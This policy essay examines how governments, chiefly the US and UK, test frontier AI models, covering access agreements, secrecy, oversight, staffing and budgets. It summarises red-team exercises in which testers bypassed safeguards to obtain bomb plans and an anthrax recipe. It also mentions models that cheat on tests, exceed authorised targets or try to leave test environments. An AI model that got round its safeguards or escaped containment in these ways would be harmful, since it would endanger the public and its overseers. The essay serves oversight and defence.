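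Safety testing continued throughout the dispute, and Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI in May while both lawsuits were pending. But the dispute did affect the testing centre. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, lost the post after four days, and that White House officials had been concerned about his past at Anthropic. NSPM-11 allows a partial separation, since agencies may exempt a company from contract termination for up to a year at a time for reasons that include test and evaluation arrangements.

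### Boundaries and their costs

Civil-liberties groups have focused more on how agencies use AI and data than on testing. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) supported Anthropic in the Washington case (ACLU and CDT, *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae*, 2026). Such groups have long asked Congress to require a warrant before officials search Section 702 data for Americans' messages, and to stop agencies from buying data that they would need a warrant to demand. The House of Representatives passed a bill on such purchases in April 2024, but the Senate did not. Both reforms would narrow what "all lawful uses" can include, but neither would govern a test copy, so access agreements need their own rules.

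The most important safeguard is purpose limitation. The agreement would let officials use the model, the transcripts and the findings only to assess and reduce risks, not to investigate people, run operations or train a government model. An agency that wanted the model for its own work would have to buy it separately, under terms the developer could refuse. This could delay an emergency response by days, so the agreement might allow temporary defensive use if a senior official approves it in writing and tells the developer.

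The agreement should also exclude user data by default. Testers would then know less about how criminals behave in practice and how often a filter blocks innocent people. A developer can answer many of the testers' questions by running their queries on its own logs and returning totals, although the testers would have to trust its count. If officials believe a particular user is planning an attack, investigators can seek a warrant.

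Deletion dates limit what a later government can do with material that an earlier one collected. When a test ended, its accounts would close and testers would delete their copies of the model. They would delete the transcripts after, say, a year. This would weaken the science, because testers could no longer re-mark old answers if they discovered cheating or a faulty question. They could keep the scores and their own test questions for longer, since neither contains personal data. American agencies would need an approved schedule for destroying the files, because federal law forbids them to discard records at will.

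Separate teams would keep people who run espionage operations from handling the copies of models used for testing. CAISI is the natural place for testing because it has no spying mission, and NSA specialists could advise it on classified questions. But few people can do this work, and separate teams would need more of them. Separation also slows the exchange of ideas. Agencies can reduce that delay by letting espionage staff brief testers freely, while testers pass back only warnings that defenders need.

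Testers who find a software flaw should tell its maker unless a senior board decides otherwise. The United States has had a published process of this kind since 2017. It generally favors disclosure, and the NSA serves as its secretariat. The government has said that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but has not said how many it withheld. The process also allows for agreements that restrict disclosure, so a nondisclosure clause meant to protect an AI developer could keep a flaw in someone else's software secret. Access agreements should rule this out. Executive Order 14409 does not state a presumption of disclosure for Gold Eagle, in which the NSA takes part.

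Disclosing a flaw deprives intelligence agencies of a way into their targets' systems. The public gains more from disclosure if someone else would have found the flaw anyway. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws in a year. At that rate, an agency could often keep a flaw secret safely for some time. But the estimate dates from when people did the searching. If a model found the flaw in a test, anyone with a similar model may find it within months, which makes keeping it secret much more dangerous.

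Finally, the agency should log every use of a test copy, including who ran it, when and for what stated purpose. Otherwise nobody could tell whether staff had kept to the purpose limit. The log would be sensitive, because the classified questions in it would show what the government fears or plans. Keeping the questions in a separate sealed file would let an inspector check the pattern of use without reading them all. An operator could still hide misuse by recording a false purpose, so the inspector would need the power to open the file.

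## Secrecy, conflicts of interest and oversight

A log of every test protects people only if someone outside the testing team can read it and act on it. Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's three conditions for accountability: outsiders can see what a body does, a competent forum can make it explain itself, and the forum can impose consequences. He rates American regulation of AI medical devices as strong on all three. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of its decisions and a database of harmful events, faces questions from Congress and advisory committees, and can recall a device. The American agencies that test frontier models publish far less than the FDA does.

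### What needs to stay secret

Some findings, such as a working jailbreak or an unpatched software flaw, would directly help an attacker. Details of a model's internals are the developer's property, and classified test questions can reveal what a government knows about weapons. The case for secrecy is less clear for the threshold at which a model's cyber abilities count as dangerous. Publishing the threshold would tell developers what to expect, but a developer that wanted to avoid review could adjust its model to score just below it.

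None of this justifies hiding the basic record of a test. An agency could publish the model's name and version, the dates, who ran the test, their level of access, the kinds of harm they looked for and what the developer changed afterwards. It could do so on the day the model is released, to avoid revealing an unannounced product, or later if a flaw still needed a patch. The record would be useful even without the results, because someone who knew that UK AISI had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would give little weight to a reassuring finding.

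A complete register would also reveal when a developer had refused testing, because its frontier model would go on sale without an entry. Customers might mistake an entry for official approval, so each entry would need a plain statement that testing is not certification.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), a watchdog for the US Congress, showed in November 2026 that an agency can publish findings without revealing how to carry out an attack. Its staff covertly asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to help plan bombings or attacks on the electrical grid. Each model produced a plan in less than 12 hours once the testers had bypassed its safeguards, and experts judged the plans workable, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO withheld its prompts, the recipes and the name of the model behind each plan. Readers could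 tell that the safeguards on all four products had failed, but not which product did worst.

### The unpublished American framework

On 4 August 2026, several large technology companies went to Washington to review the voluntary framework that agencies had drawn up under Executive Order 14409 (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The White House planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to three people who spoke to Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026), and no public copy was known as of early December.

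The order requires a classified process for measuring cyber abilities, but it does not require officials to publish the framework around it. Some of the framework leaked, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it calls for high-security storage of the models, detailed logs of who uses them, and review by officials from several offices. Knowing that these precautions exist would be of little use to an attacker but more useful to developers and the public, because the precautions affect whether it is safe to hand over a model.

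Secrecy also affects competition. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to take part without seeing the terms. Developers of open-source models were largely absent from the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*), and a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) feared that the government was quietly deciding who got a head start.

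### CAISI's missing reports

CAISI used to publish some of its evaluations, including one of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described this as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees.

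Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research where possible. He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and had let CAISI warn American businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked why CAISI no longer published information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

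The halt may not have been complete at first. The committee's own summary, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), refers to material missing from CAISI's "latest" output, which implies that the centre was still publishing something. By 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Yet on 24 November the centre asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). CAISI therefore still publishes advice on how to test, but no longer publishes the results for particular models, which outsiders need to judge whether it follows that advice.

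### What Britain publishes

UK AISI is much more open. Its reports on the Zero Energy range and the July incident describe its own mistakes as well as what the models did. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes two more publications from the same summer: an engineering playbook for testers and a guide to good practice that the institute wrote with its foreign counterparts.

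The institute publishes all this by choice. No British law requires it to list every model it tests, or requires ministers to tell Parliament when a developer refuses access. The public learned from the press that the institute had not received Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Members of Parliament can question ministers about a refusal only if they know it happened.

A simple way to close this gap would be to require ministers to tell Parliament, within, say, two weeks of a frontier model's release, if the institute had asked for the model and not received it. Naming the company might damage a relationship that depends on consent, but it would also give the company a reason to agree, because it could no longer refuse privately.

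### Who has a reason to bend the process

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps write the standard, and its director then applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and authority to catch an error. The NSA also wants advanced models for its own work, which gives it a motive to set the threshold low and see more of them early. There is no public evidence that it has done so, but the suspicion cannot be tested because the threshold is classified.

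Testers who depend on a developer's goodwill may soften or omit harsh conclusions for fear of losing access to the next model. UK AISI's experience shows that criticism does not always end access. It published its unflattering findings about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But readers see only what the institute decides to publish. GAO avoided the problem by testing without the developers' knowledge, which was possible only because the products were already on sale.

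Staff who move between developers and testing bodies bring skills that governments badly need, but also loyalties to former employers and perhaps shares in them. American ethics rules generally bar officials from working on specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year. A criminal law also bars them from taking part in decisions that affect their own investments or a company with which they are negotiating a job. That law does not cover a tester who only hopes that a developer will hire them one day.

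Excluding people because of where they once worked can do damage too. Collin Burns was removed as CAISI's director in April 2026, and Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. Axios reported that Chris Fall would succeed him, but Fall resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was also acting as the centre's director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación.

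Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and without published results outsiders would struggle to notice whether findings had been altered or toned down.

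Officials who choose trusted partners for early access control a valuable benefit. A bank that receives a model weeks before its competitors do can repair its systems sooner, and may also learn sooner how to build products with it. In August it was unclear who would qualify, or whether foreign governments could. Officials could reward an ally or leave out a critic, and the company left out would have no published rule to cite. Retaliation is a real risk, since a federal judge found the same month that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

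### Independent assessors and public criteria

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed two changes on 9 October 2026. Under the first, the Department of Defense would choose some federally funded research and development centres to assess frontier models against the standard. These centres are non-profit or university-run laboratories that work mainly for the government. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Security agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in the federal programme for approving cloud services.

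Under the second change, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. For example, an applicant might have to run a hospital network or maintain widely used software, and be able to keep a model secure. A rejected applicant could then argue that it met the criteria.

The group accepts that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. However, the centres may have few people free at short notice, and any delay in assessing a model could leave defenders less time before its release. Each additional laboratory is also another place where thieves could steal a model or its test results.

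These centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on fees from the companies whose models they would assess. But the NSA, which is part of the Department of Defense, sponsors one of the candidates, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A centre might hesitate to tell its main sponsor that the sponsor's benchmark is wrong. Congress could reduce that pressure by letting assessors send their disagreements directly to its intelligence committees.

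Hackers could use a published list of partners to work out where to look for an unreleased model. Publishing the selection criteria would do less harm, though companies might shape their applications to fit them. Officials could publish the criteria and the number of partners in each industry without naming the organisations.

### The White House accord and company auditors

The companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI accord in September 2026 will have their own auditors. Trump described the arrangement as "tremendous self-policing". On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the White House announced dates, CNA reported.

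- **By 31 December 2026**, each company agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each company committed to have minimum standards for those controls in place. An independent committee of its board "will aim to" meet by the same date to review compliance.

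A developer's auditor may find weaknesses in the company's controls, but it cannot oversee the government, because it works for the company and examines the company's conduct. It has no right to read the NSA's logs, ask why officials rejected a trusted partner, or find out whether CAISI suppressed a result. If an intelligence officer misused a test copy of a model, the auditor would probably never know.

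The arrangement is weak even as a check on developers, because a company can choose a lenient auditor and limit what that auditor examines. American accounting has the same basic conflict of interest, since companies pay the firms that audit their books. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a public board in 2002 to register, inspect and discipline those firms, but the accord includes no such board.

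Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the White House task force, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance and enforce the rules. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he said, according to MeriTalk. But the following month the Associated Press noted that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights group, asked what role was left for government testing if companies were hiring their own evaluators. One answer is that a government can compare competing companies and use classified knowledge, though this helps outsiders only if someone can check how well it does so.

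### What a "pass" should mean in law

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI issues certificates. A good result means that particular testers did not find the danger they were looking for in one version of a model in a limited time. When the British government launched its institute in 2023, it said the institute's evaluations were not meant to declare any system safe.

A developer might still cite a good test result in court if someone sued over harm its model caused. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence that a product was not defective, but a jury can decide otherwise. Kupor referred to existing product-liability law as one way the government would hold developers to account, which suggests the task force does not see testing as a replacement for that law.

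Whether FDA review of a medical device blocks a lawsuit depends on a federal statute and the type of review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a device barred most state-law claims that the device was unsafe, because a federal statute overrode state requirements. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for full approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had refused this protection to a device that the FDA had cleared as equivalent to an older one, after a type of review that took about 20 hours. No such statute applies to voluntary model tests, and CAISI looks for a few severe dangers, whereas the FDA's full review covers the safety of the device as a whole.

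Some legal protection could still encourage developers to cooperate. A company that volunteers for a test takes a risk, because a warning it ignores becomes evidence that it knew of the danger. If a good result did not help the company in court, its lawyers might advise against requesting a test. Complete immunity would go too far, since it would leave people injured by dangers the test missed unable to recover damages from the developer, and would give the developer less reason to keep looking for problems after release.

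A narrower rule would let a good result count as evidence of reasonable care, but only for the danger and model version that officials tested. The developer would lose this benefit if it had withheld information, changed the model significantly or failed to fix a reported flaw. The developer would also have to let the injured person's lawyers see the result. It could not rely on a classified result, because nobody could challenge it properly.

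People harmed by a model that officials had wrongly passed could rarely sue the US government, because federal law protects officials' policy judgements from claims for damages. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because they alleged that officials had licensed it without test data that the rules required. A victim of a badly tested AI model would need a similar mandatory rule, and would have trouble finding one in an unpublished voluntary framework.

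### Who could check the testers

| Check | What it can examine | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Files and logs in one agency or department, including classified ones | Investigate, recommend changes and report to Congress | Cannot order changes |
| Legislative committee with security clearance | Classified briefings and documents | Question officials, demand records and change laws or budgets | Cannot freely publish what it learns |
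| Court | Evidence relevant to a case | Order officials to act or stop | Someone with a right to sue must come forward |
| Report required by law | Whatever the law specifies | Inform lawmakers and the public on fixed dates | The agency writes it |
| Outside audit | Whatever the law or a contract opens to it | Repeat or review the agency's work | May not get classified material |

The easiest improvement would be for Congress to require an annual report listing tests, refusals and trusted-partner decisions, with a classified annex for the sensitive parts. It would be easier to hold CAISI to such a requirement if the agency had its own statute. MeriTalk reported in May 2026 that Representative Jay Obernolte would introduce a bill to provide one. By July, a dispute over whether the bill should override state laws had all but ended its chances in that Congress, according to Transformer's *Making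 CAISI the AI agency we need*.

An agency could leave embarrassing tests out of its own report, so an inspector general should compare a sample of entries with the sealed logs. The Commerce Department's inspector general covers CAISI, and the NSA has its own, but neither has authority over the whole process. CAISI's staff now informally report to the White House, which has no inspector general. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general, as President Trump did with about 17 in January 2025.

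Committees have more power, but it is divided among them. In Congress, the intelligence committees oversee the NSA while others oversee the Commerce Department. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the NCSC's parent agency, but UK AISI belongs to a science and technology department that answers to a different committee. A single member of Congress can do little alone. Budd and Khanna could only ask in their letters of June and August, whereas a committee chair can usually demand documents. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO tests, is expected to chair the Senate's homeland security committee when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

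Courts act late and only on the dispute in front of them. The lawsuit over the suspension of Fable 5 ended without a ruling once the model was available again. A company that is not told why it wasn't chosen as a trusted partner may not know it has a case.

An outside audit can examine the technical work in more depth. GAO has shown that it can test models, and it works for Congress, not for the agencies or the developers. So far it has tested only finished products with their safeguards on. To judge whether the NSA or CAISI had missed something in an unreleased model, GAO's staff would need the agency's transcripts, the same version of the model and clearance to read the classified questions. Intelligence agencies have often resisted GAO's inquiries, so Congress would probably have to write that access into law.

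## The staff, money and computing that assessment needs

Oversight is of little use if the testing body lacks the people to assess a model properly. A meaningful assessment requires government staff who can, without relying on the developer's judgement, choose the threat, build or adapt a test for it, bring out the model's full ability, judge how uncertain the result is, challenge the developer's account, and advise a minister in time to act. The developer still supplies the model, and contractors may help, as SpecterOps did with the Zero Energy range, but officials decide what to test and understand the results well enough to defend them.

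If a minister asks whether an unreleased model would let a small criminal gang shut down a hospital, staff have to decide which kind of attack to study and build an imitation hospital network or adapt an existing one. If the model fails, they must find out whether it would have succeeded with a better prompt or tool. If it succeeds twice in ten attempts, they have to explain how little ten attempts can prove. The developer may say that its filters would stop the gang, so staff also need to try to get past them. The minister needs the answer while hospitals still have time to prepare. UK AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

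Rerunning a public benchmark takes much less skill. One programmer can do it in a day or two, and a sudden jump in the score can show where to send scarce testers. But the questions may have been in the model's training data, and a general coding score does not show whether the model could help a gang break into a hospital's computer systems.

Reading the developer's report is even easier, but it tells officials only about what the company chose to measure. For example, OpenAI's own test of whether GPT-6 Astra kept to its authorised targets produced a much more reassuring result than UK AISI's. Most of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) were better prepared institutionally than in technical evaluation.

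### Skills, secure rooms and computing

In May 2026, a reporter watched four UK AISI specialists try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe. This kind of test needs machine-learning engineers to write the algorithm and a microbiologist to judge whether the recipe would work. The New York Times describes the institute's staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers.

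Cyber tests need people who know how intruders behave and can build a realistic target network. Statisticians decide how many attempts to run and how to treat refusals and cheating. Software engineers keep hundreds of runs going at once, and security staff keep agents inside the test environment. Someone also has to summarise the results in a page that a minister can act on.

Assessors need isolated computers for dangerous tests and secure storage for the developer's confidential material. Classified work also requires approved rooms, separate networks and staff with security clearances.

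The computing a government needs depends on its level of access. If testers work through an interface, the model runs on the developer's machines. To test an open-weight model on its own machines, a government needs enough memory to load it. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight, while a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has only 640. Retraining the model takes several times more memory.

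Repeated attempts also become expensive. If testers gave 12 models 20 tasks each and ran every task 59 times to catch abilities that appear in only 5% of attempts, they would need 14,160 runs. The median Zero Energy runs cost $168 and $429, and at those prices the total would be between $2.4 million and $6.1 million. Shorter tasks would cost much less.

Developers sometimes supply the computing, as Anthropic promised to do for American government tests. This saves public money, but a tester who depends on the developer's computing may have to stop when the developer says so.

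### An estimate of the staff required

Suppose a government tests 12 models a year for four kinds of risk, and testing one model for one risk takes four people three weeks. That comes to 12 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 576 person-weeks. If each person works 44 weeks a year, the government needs about 13 full-time testers, not counting the staff who build the tests, run the computers and manage the team.

| Models a year | Length of each test | Person-weeks | Full-time testers |
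|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 weeks | 576 | 13 |
| 12 | 4 weeks, about the 20 business days in the European code | 768 | 17 |
| 12 | 6 weeks | 1,152 | 26 |
| 24 | 3 weeks | 1,152 | 26 |
| 24 | 6 weeks | 2,304 | 52 |

These averages understate the staff needed by a body that has to meet release dates. Testing one model for all four risks at the same time takes 16 people, more than the 13 in the first row. Releases also overlap. Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out two days apart in September 2026, and testing two models at once would take 32 people.

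Between releases, those 32 people could build new tests. They might build one major test a year for each of the four kinds of risk. If each test takes six people five months, which is how long UK AISI spent on Zero Energy, the four would take about 528 person-weeks. Testing and building together would then need 1,104 of the 1,408 person-weeks that 32 people can provide in a year. They would spend the rest writing up results, repeating failed runs and learning how new models work.

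Perhaps 13 support staff for computing, security, management and advice to ministers would bring the team to about 45. The numbers of support staff and of people building tests are assumptions, and a government that tested only for cyber risks could need far fewer people. At an assumed average cost of $175,000 each, including pensions and taxes, 45 people would cost about $7.9 million a year.

### How four testing bodies compare

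Published figures allow only a rough comparison of UK AISI, CAISI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and the EU AI Office.

| Body | Technical staff | Budget | Computing | Completed evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 in June 2026 | £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million planned for 2026/27, before an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | Priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion | More than 30 models by December 2025 |
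| CAISI | No public figure | $10 million a year in 2026 | No public figure | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| NSA centre | No public figure | No public figure | No public figure | No public figure |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff of all kinds in 2025 | No separate figure for testing | No public figure | No sign of one under Article 92 by early December 2026 |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a budget of about £66 million in the financial year that ended in March 2026. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), planned £60 million for each of the next four years, which it described as enough to "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £57 million buys in 2026/27. In June 2026, the institute's website still listed its budget as £66 million per financial year.

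The four years at £60 million a year add up to £240 million. Mint's *AI oversight* mentions both this total and the £66 million annual budget, which could make them look like separate sums. The £360 million in The New York Times must also cover several years, although the newspaper compares it with CAISI's budget for a single year.

The institute will now get more than DSIT had planned. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million on 24 October, and the Budget confirmed the sum. The announcement gives no annual figure, but if the institute spent the money evenly over the three years from April 2027, its budget would rise to £100 million a year.

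**UK AISI's staff and computing.** The UK AI Security Institute's website lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, while The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in all. Another of the institute's pages still lists "over 30 technical staff", probably an older figure. The institute uses national computing facilities worth £1.5 billion, but other researchers use them too, so that figure does not show how much computing the institute itself gets.

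CAISI has a budget of $10 million, which the Associated Press estimates is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That matches the British body's budget of £60 million, or about $80 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used. Pay for the imagined team of 45 would use most of CAISI's budget, and 14,160 Zero Energy runs would push the total over $10 million.

CAISI and UK AISI probably differ less in testing than in funding. The Department of Commerce tells CAISI to work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on evaluations, and CAISI's $10 million does not include those agencies' staff. UK AISI spends some of its money on research into safeguards and has more than £15 million to give in grants.

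On 25 June 2026, the House science committee approved a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Even if the bill had passed, Congress would still have had to provide the money separately. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to La Nación.

The NSA's budget is classified, and Executive Order 14409 gave the agency no new money for its testing role. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking work will have. The NSA almost certainly has the cyber specialists and secure computers it needs, but outsiders cannot tell how many of its staff test models.

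**The EU AI Office** has 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists. They also work on the AI Act's other rules and on promoting AI. In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside technical help with assessing AI risks. The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the four bodies but has not yet shown publicly that it can carry out a major evaluation.

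The counts of completed evaluations are not comparable either. UK AISI counted models and CAISI counted evaluations, so ten models tested for four risks could be 10 in one count and 40 in the other. The two bodies also test together, and both could count a joint test as their own. Khanna reports that in July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

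### Pay and the time it takes to hire

UK AISI pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. The New York Times reports that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a government "tour of duty". Most American federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000. Paying 45 people $2 million a year each would cost $90 million, more than UK AISI's whole planned budget for 2026/27 before the October increase.

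A government does not have to match developers' pay for everyone. The pay gap is widest for engineers who have built frontier models and much smaller for biologists, statisticians and many security specialists. A testing body can also offer work that few other employers have. Xander Davies, an American computer scientist, chose UK AISI over a technology job in San Francisco and now leads its red team. The team recently broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Davies told The New York Times that companies strengthen their systems in response to the team's findings.

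Recruits from developers may also have to give up shares to avoid a conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth, the chair of UK AISI, sold his early stake in Anthropic after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and as of May 2026 it looked as if investors might soon value it at $900 billion.

If testers on a tour of duty stay for two years on average, a team of 45 has to replace about 22 people every year. Those who leave take with them knowledge of how earlier tests went wrong, and their replacements need time to learn the institute's tools.

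Hiring can take longer than a model stays at the frontier. In 2024 a new American top-secret clearance took about eight months on average. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than five months of 2026. Agencies can limit the delay by reserving clearances for the jobs that need them, since testers without clearance can work on ordinary cyber ranges. American clearances are normally open only to citizens, which excludes many of the AI researchers who work in the United States.

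Borrowing staff is faster than recruiting them. An intelligence agency can second an officer who already has clearance, and a university can release a biologist for a year. UK AISI takes people from both kinds of institution, and its interim director in mid-2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. But the lending organisation can recall its staff, and an engineer on loan from a developer could not properly test that developer's model. Executive Order 14409 also directed the federal personnel office to expand the hiring of cyber specialists through the US Tech Force, which brings technologists into government for fixed terms.

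Britain's new money may make recruitment harder for UK AISI as well as easier, because two other bodies it funds will recruit some of the same people. The same Budget provides £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It also includes £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

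### Four days as director

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He had the kind of experience that governments struggle to recruit, but he lost the job after four days. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk the month before.

Accounts differ on why Burns left. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes sources who said the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of starting the job. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction. Both accounts could be true, because the official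 did not explain why the department changed its mind.

Fall held the post for only three months, Axios reported on 20 July. Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House had forced him out too, but the Commerce Department confirmed only that he was resigning.

Uncertainty about who was in charge may have contributed. Around the time Burns was appointed, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to CNA. In October a White House official gave problems coordinating with the Commerce Department as a reason for moving three of CAISI's senior staff closer to the White House, though the centre has few to spare on its $10 million budget.

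The Associated Press reported in November that staff had left CAISI, but did not connect their departures to Burns's removal. Nobody has counted the people who decided not to apply. Still, anyone leaving a developer for CAISI now has to consider that the administration may fall out with their former employer, and higher pay does little to reduce that risk. A fixed term of several years, with dismissal only for misconduct or failure to do the job, would better protect a director. It would also make the centre's direction harder for a new government to change, and the president might challenge such limits in court.

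### Will AI tools reduce the staff needed?

Testers already need software to read their results. UK AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens in a single attempt, which would be roughly 75 million words of ordinary English. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 5,000 hours to read that much. Much of the record is repeated text and computer output, but nobody could read even a tenth of it for every run. A language model can search it for errors, cheating and attempts to leave the test.

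AI can also write test code, invent variations of a question and try jailbreaks. In the anthrax test, an algorithm sent thousands of prompts, but it still took four experts to run the exercise.

No published figures show how many testers such tools can replace, but the staffing estimate allows a rough calculation. Suppose running tests and reading transcripts takes half of the 576 person-weeks, and AI tools cut that half by 80%. The total falls to about 346 person-weeks, so the government would need eight testers instead of 13. If the same tools help developers release models twice as often, it would need about 16. AI tools could therefore help a small team test more models without reducing the number of testers the government needs.

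People also have to check the tools. If a model reads transcripts to look for cheating, for example, testers need to see it catch all of 59 randomly chosen known cases to be 95% confident that it misses no more than about one in twenty. They have to find those cases by hand first, and repeat the check when models start to cheat in new ways. A model that runs the tests can itself exceed its instructions, so it needs the same containment as the model under test.

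The best tools for assessing models often come from the developers being assessed. A government that uses one company's model to assess that company's next model may miss faults the two share, and the company could change or withdraw the tool during a test. Using a competitor's model reduces this dependence on the company, though models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes. Running an open-weight model on the government's own computers would avoid the dependence, but that model may be less capable than the one being tested.

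## What governments without their own testers can do

As of December 2026, most governments could not carry out a meaningful assessment of a frontier model. Few employ close to the 45 people that regular testing would take, and a government that did would still need a developer willing to supply the model. The great majority of states have no body like UK AISI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten countries besides the UK that do, including France and Japan.

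### What a comparison of 24 countries measured

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published the broadest comparison of national capacity. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. The contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which all have a commercial interest in AI rules.

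The sample has 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). The researchers chose the countries partly for how much public information was available, so those that publish little about AI are probably underrepresented.

The researchers used documents public by 31 August 2026 to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has a national AI safety institute. They grouped the questions under 22 indicators and gave each country a tier of S (the highest), A, B, C or D on each indicator. They treated S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements". They did not rank the countries or combine the tiers into a national score.

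| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Red teaming, system-level evaluation and safety audits | At most 9 |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near-misses | 6 |
| Controls on deployment | 5 |

The red-teaming indicator comes closest to measuring model testing, but a high tier does not prove that a government can test models. A country reaches tier A if its institutions have published red-team results both for a particular model and for a whole system or agent. Companies and universities count as institutions, so a country could reach tier A while its government employed no testers. None of the 130 questions covers how many testers a government has or whether they have examined an unreleased model.

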